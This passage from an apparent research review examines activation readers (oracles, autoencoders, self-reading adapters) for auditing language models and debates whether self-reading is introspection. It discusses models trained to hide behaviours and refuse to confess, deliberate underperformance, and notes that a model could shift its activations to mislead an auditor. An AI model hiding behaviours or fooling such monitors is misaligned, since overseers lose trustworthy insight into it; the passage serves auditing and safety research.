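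Saving activations is practical for *Universal Activation Verbalizer* because it uses one vector per text. If the target model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, the vectors for all 469,000 training texts take up about 4 GB. Activation Oracles can receive a vector for every token of a text. Saving those vectors for a million 100-token texts would take 1.6 TB for a single layer of Llama-3.3-70B, so Karvonen and colleagues recompute activations during training.

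Natural language autoencoders take much more compute to train than oracles. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. An oracle for a model of that size should take about 35 GPU-hours, judging by the 8B and 70B oracles. Training an autoencoder involves training two large models at once, and the reader has to write several descriptions of every activation before it can learn from them.

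Some of that training may be unnecessary. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on Qwen3-8B, every measure improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, recovery of Taboo words kept improving, but descriptions became worse at indicating how the target had solved a maths problem or when a book was written. The best stopping point depends on what an auditor wants to find.

Starting from an autoencoder isn't an efficient way to train a better oracle, either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned readers for Claude Opus 4.6 to answer questions, starting from different stages of autoencoder training. Readers that had instead been trained to reproduce the text before an activation often did about as well and took less compute to train.

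### When the target changes

A developer may produce dozens of versions of a model, and training a new 70B oracle for just ten of them would take 900 H200-hours. Retraining is usually unnecessary after light fine-tuning, since an oracle trained on the original chat model can read activations from its Taboo variants.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the same holds for natural language autoencoders. They took the released autoencoders for four models and applied them unchanged to 20 Taboo variants of each. They measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations, and how much this affected the variance the autoencoder could explain. The shift is

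$$\text{shift} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{ft}}, h_{\text{orig}})}{\sigma^2},$$

where $h_{\text{ft}}$ and $h_{\text{orig}}$ are the fine-tuned and original models' activations at the same token of the same prompt, both scaled to a fixed length, and $\sigma^2$ is the original model's variance across neutral prompts. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning changed an activation about as much as switching to a different neutral prompt would.

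| Target | Median shift, Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, Taboo prompts | Change in variance explained, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.300 | +0.101 | +0.091 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.263 | −0.019 | +0.045 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.516 | −0.045 | +0.048 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.720 | −0.309 | −0.075 |

Reconstruction remained good for the first three models. The small losses for Gemma on Taboo prompts were not statistically significant for any variant. Fine-tuning may have made the activations more uniform and therefore easier to reconstruct, so the gains don't necessarily mean that the autoencoder interpreted the fine-tuned models better than the originals.

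Llama was the exception, and its losses were largest on Taboo prompts, the prompts an auditor would most want to check. The size of the shift only partly explains this, because Llama's autoencoder also lost more accuracy than the others for a shift of the same size. But it started from a higher level, so even its worst results were comparable to those for the original Qwen model.

The descriptions of the Llama variants probably still captured some of the change. A description that ignored the fine-tuning completely would rebuild something close to the original activation, and the variance explained should then fall by about as much as the shift, 0.72. The actual drop was 0.31. (This is a rough comparison, because it assumes that the autoencoder's usual errors are unrelated to the changes from fine-tuning.)

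Torrielli and colleagues found more direct evidence by applying the same four autoencoders to 12 Taboo models, three fine-tuned from each original model. The descriptions named the hidden word at 14 to 27% of token positions, even though the prompts didn't contain it. At positions where the text was identical for all three variants of a model, the descriptions named the right variant's word 12 to 25% of the time and another variant's word at most 2.8% of the time. The unchanged autoencoders were therefore picking up what fine-tuning had added.

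Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested other fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Reconstruction did not change significantly for three models trained on bad advice and one trained to sound more human. However, the original autoencoder was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had been further pretrained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. A reader may therefore fail on a model with the same architecture as its original target. Nobody has established how much further training a target can undergo before its reader fails.

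An auditor can easily detect such a failure in an autoencoder by measuring reconstruction on a few prompts, without knowing any right answers. An oracle has no such check, so the auditor needs test questions with known answers, although the oracle's owner can still measure how far the target's activations have shifted.

A reader that has become less accurate may only need further training. Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder further on differences between the activations of six Taboo models and those of the original model. For Taboo models not used in this training, the share of descriptions that named the hidden word rose from 9% to 36%. With the Gemma-3-12B autoencoder, the share rose only from 6% to 10%. They didn't try the two larger models because it would have taken too much compute.

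When an unrelated model replaces the target, a self-reader has to be retrained, starting from the new model's weights. A separate decoder needs only new maps and can keep its LoRA, which avoids training and storing another one. This probably saves less time than memory, because training the maps still requires backpropagating through the whole decoder.

Kim and colleagues' shared space needs the least training to update. Adding a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers means training about 25 million parameters, a tenth as many as in the map in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, for 3,000 steps. Kim and colleagues added ten more models of various sizes this way, and results were nearly as good with 10,000 text positions as with the full 100,000. The existing components don't change, so adding a model can't break existing readers, but only models that pass the screening can be added.

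## Is a model that reads its own activations introspecting?

Some researchers say that a model with a self-reading adapter explains itself, because the adapter runs on the target's own weights. Belinda Li and colleagues use the term "self-explaining", but say in a footnote that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the reader and not the target. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies LatentQA readers and Activation Oracles as external models. The disagreement is partly about what introspection means, and partly the result of using one word for three different procedures.

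### Where the report gets its information

An Activation Oracle answers questions about an earlier run, and the saved vector is its only link to that run.

Researchers can also ask a model about its state in the same run, without changing its weights or copying its activations. Attention lets the model use vectors it computed at earlier tokens, so an earlier state can influence the answer. But a vector computed at layer 20 can affect only the layers above it, at that token or later ones, unless the model generates text and reads it back. An oracle that receives the same vector at layer 1 can process it with almost the whole network. In the same run, however, the model also has the full text of the conversation and may work out its answer from that.

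Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, pass in no activations at all. They train one LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned versions of a model describe what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning added $B_iA_i$ to a weight matrix and the describing adapter adds $BA$, the layer computes

$$h = W_0x + B_iA_ix + BAx,$$

so both changes are active while the model answers. For training, they made 4,660 versions of a model. Each had a favourite topic, such as the NBA, that it brought up only when a message began with a secret code. The adapter learned to make all of them answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

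On 100 further versions of Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 on a 5-point scale. Without the adapter, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and guesses at the topic based on replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The question didn't include the code, so the topic must have come from the fine-tuned weights. But the adapter scored only 1.25 on models fine-tuned on news stories, and an adapter trained to name the codes got none of 100 right.

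Goel and colleagues leave open whether their adapter responds to weights or to activations. A network never receives its own weights as input, so the fine-tuning can presumably affect the answer only through the activations the model produces as it processes the question. If so, the model produces both the state and the report in the same run, and the adapter enables it to report information that it wouldn't report without the adapter.

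Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to Llama-3.3-70B and many more kinds of behaviour. They tested it on AuditBench, 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to confess them. An AI investigator found the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 44% with the best of the tools that inspect a model's internals, which included Activation Oracles. In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, adding a single trained vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had the information in a usable form. They distinguish these reports about traits (what a model tends to do) from reports about its current state, and they don't claim that their method achieves introspection.

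### Competing definitions

In philosophy, privileged access is a way of knowing your own mind that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognise without observing your own behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether introspection in a language model requires anything similar.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and claimed to have read it aloud several times, which doesn't qualify because the claim only imitated how human writers talk. In another example, Gemini wrote a sentence and judged from it whether its sampling temperature was high or low. This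 does qualify, because the temperature influenced the sentence and the sentence influenced the judgement.

Siyuan Song and colleagues object to this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. If someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer later, you can correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. They define introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge could get it with the same amount of computation or less.

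They also found that the causal link in the temperature example was weak. Four GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. This helps explain why the models guessed the temperature no better than chance, whether the text was their own or another model's.

By Binder and colleagues' definition, as Shenoy and colleagues summarise it, introspection is a model's access to facts about itself that it couldn't derive from its training data alone.

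### Does an Activation Oracle qualify?

An oracle that names a Taboo model's secret word and a Qwen decoder that reads Llama's activations both have the causal link that Comșa and Shanahan require. But their definition of introspection covers only self-reports, which must draw on the model's internal activity while it is producing the report. They also prefer reports within a single response, because any model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had been there from the start. An oracle answers in a later run with altered weights, so it probably doesn't qualify as introspecting.

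It is hard to show that an oracle meets the definition of introspection from Binder and colleagues. The clearest evidence that an oracle uses the activations comes from tests in which the target has learned a secret that the oracle hasn't. But in those tests the two have been trained differently, so the oracle is reporting on another version of the model. When the target is unmodified, the oracle comes as close as it can to reporting on itself, but its answer may come from what both learned in training rather than from the activations.

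Under the definition from Song and colleagues, whether the oracle introspects depends on what the third party may use. Anyone with the weights and the saved activations can load the oracle's adapter and get the same answer with the same compute, so the oracle has no privileged access. If the third party has to use an unrelated model, whether the oracle has an advantage depends on the task and the training. Qwen nearly matched Llama at reading Llama's activations in one study but fell far behind in another. More training might close that gap, but it is unclear from the definition whether the compute used for training counts.

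### Decoding or self-knowledge?

One argument for calling this decoding rather than introspection is that the model receives the vector as an input, in place of a word embedding. Many models describe photographs that enter the same way, and nobody would call that introspection. Karvonen and colleagues themselves treat activations as an additional kind of input. The weights that read the vector also differ slightly from those that produced it.

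The target also makes no use of the reading. Comșa and Shanahan quote a definition by Kammerer and Frankish, in which an introspecting system represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. An oracle's answer goes to an auditor after the target's run is over, and with the adapter off, the target behaves the same as it would have without the question.

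Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even privileged access wouldn't be enough for introspection. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review also uses its own hidden states, and nobody thinks it is introspecting. They require a representation about another representation, such as a representation that the model's normal state has been disturbed.

An oracle may be doing something simpler than introspecting, since a vector that points towards "tree" could just make the word "tree" more likely. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic does not count such cases as introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. If you stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" without having recognised anything about its own state.

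One argument for calling this introspection is that a self-reader interprets the vector much as the target does. Its ability to interpret a direction comes mostly from the same weights that the target uses to act on that direction, while a separate decoder has to learn a translation from examples. The delay between the two runs may not matter much, because people who report what they were thinking a moment ago also rely on a record of it. An outsider could use the same method, but on some theories that doesn't rule out introspection. Comșa and Shanahan cite accounts in which people work out their own mental states in basically the same way as they work out other people's.

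This defence assumes that it matters whether the reader is the target model, yet Llama-3-8B described Llama-3.1-8B's activations about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. One model's knowledge of another isn't introspection, however accurate it is. Treating "self" as a matter of degree, so that a closely related model introspects almost as much as the target itself, therefore stretches the word "introspection" too far.

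Two models' coordinates can match more or less closely. The rotated copy in the earlier toy example behaves exactly like the original but would misread the original's activations. Llama-3-8B reads Llama-3.1-8B's vectors well, even though the two models behave somewhat differently.

Predicting what the target would answer without a hint involves no vectors, so similar behaviour is what matters there. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the temperature study's researchers, raises a related objection to Binder and colleagues. If two models had different training data or learn in different ways, one may predict itself better than it predicts the other even without introspection.

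"Self-reading" is therefore a fair description of how someone built the reader, but the accuracy of such a reader is not evidence of introspection.

### Can models report on a state they are currently in?

Reports within the same run are better candidates for introspection. Lindsey tested for them with concept injection. To inject the concept of capital letters, he recorded a model's activations on text in capitals, subtracted its activations on a control text, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt. The prompt explained that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

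At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), they had almost no false alarms.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The report has to be accurate, and it has to depend causally on the state it describes. The information has to travel internally, not through the model's own earlier output. The model also has to represent internally that it is in the state before describing it. To address this last condition, he asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought, because pushing its activations towards "shouting" doesn't in itself make it answer "yes". He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that the ability is highly unreliable.

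In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model's answer described the word as an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the answer described the word as intentional. The model had apparently used its earlier activations to answer, without anyone copying them out.

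Singh and colleagues tested what such models detect. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both seemed to pass the injection test. But when the researchers injected nothing and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, both models also often reported an injected thought. When asked whether the prompt, the activations or neither had been manipulated, they couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual. Claude might do better, but researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on the version Lindsey used.

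They also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states. A simple classifier given only the input's word embeddings did at least as well, so a model could pass the test without introspecting on its hidden states.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested 821 concepts on two larger open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections, but it correctly named no more than 14% of the concepts at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

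However, injections also made Qwen agree to other things. At one setting it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and at many layers it was just as likely to report that another model had received an injection. Lederman and Mahowald still consider the detection genuine at layers where these false claims were less common. They compare it to a theory of human introspection in which people notice that something has happened and then make up the details. An oracle, by contrast, can often name a vector's content but doesn't have to notice anything, because the auditor selects the vector and asks about it.

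Training can greatly improve a model's reports on its activations during the same run. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a LoRA adapter by Rivera and Africa that detected injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and named 71.2% of concepts not used in its training. The adapter was active during the run it reported on. But the training may have created a specialised detector in the model, so Singh and colleagues tested only models without such training.

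*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses a different concern, that injected vectors are unnatural. It reports that attention heads involved in reporting injected signals also contribute moderately to reporting signals that arise on their own. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning. It proposes testing this by training a different model to predict the first model's reports.

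The explanations that models give for their decisions provide evidence from a more ordinary situation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne and colleagues had models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model then had to predict what the first would decide about a patient who differed in one or two respects. The researchers measured the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removed:

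$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

The best models in five families gave explanations of their own decisions that removed 30 to 36% of the errors. Explanations from other models that had made the same decision removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points less, depending on the family. This suggests a small amount of privileged access. But the main comparison used only explanations from other model families, so explanations from a closely related model in the same family might have worked just as well.

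### Measurement or testimony?

A model that explains its own decision in a conversation is giving something like testimony. The explanation's value depends on whether the model is honest and knows its own reasons. In one scenario used by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 decided not to swerve a car and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it did swerve when they swapped the genders of the people at risk.

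An oracle's answer is more like an instrument reading. The target doesn't generate the words, and training it to keep a secret in conversation doesn't necessarily stop an oracle from revealing it. Trust in the answer should depend on how often the oracle has been right about similar activations with known contents, and on how it answers when there is nothing to find.

Unlike most instruments, an oracle shares much of its target's knowledge and many of its habits, so it can make the same mistakes. The target may also be able to influence the reading. When Lindsey told models to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, their activations shifted towards aquariums. He didn't use an activation reader, but one might have picked up the change. A model could in principle mislead an auditor by shifting its activations in this way.

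The adapters of Shenoy and colleagues produce first-person statements, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". The wording, which sounds like a confession, comes from the adapters' training, and the adapters often attribute behaviours from their training data to models that don't have them. An auditor should therefore treat these statements as measurements too, and take their error rate into account.

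Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to two models that had learned to underperform deliberately. The adapter produced reports of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of its answers, compared with 15.8% on similar models without that behaviour. Such a report is about 2.1 times as likely from a model that deliberately underperforms as from a similar model that doesn't. An auditor who initially put the chance of deliberate underperformance at 10% would raise it to only about 19% after one such report.

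The same caution applies to how auditors word their findings. An auditor can report that "given layer-18 activations from this prompt, the oracle output 'tree' in 14 of 20 attempts", which others can check. Writing "the model admitted that its secret word is 'tree'" would attribute to the target a statement it never made.
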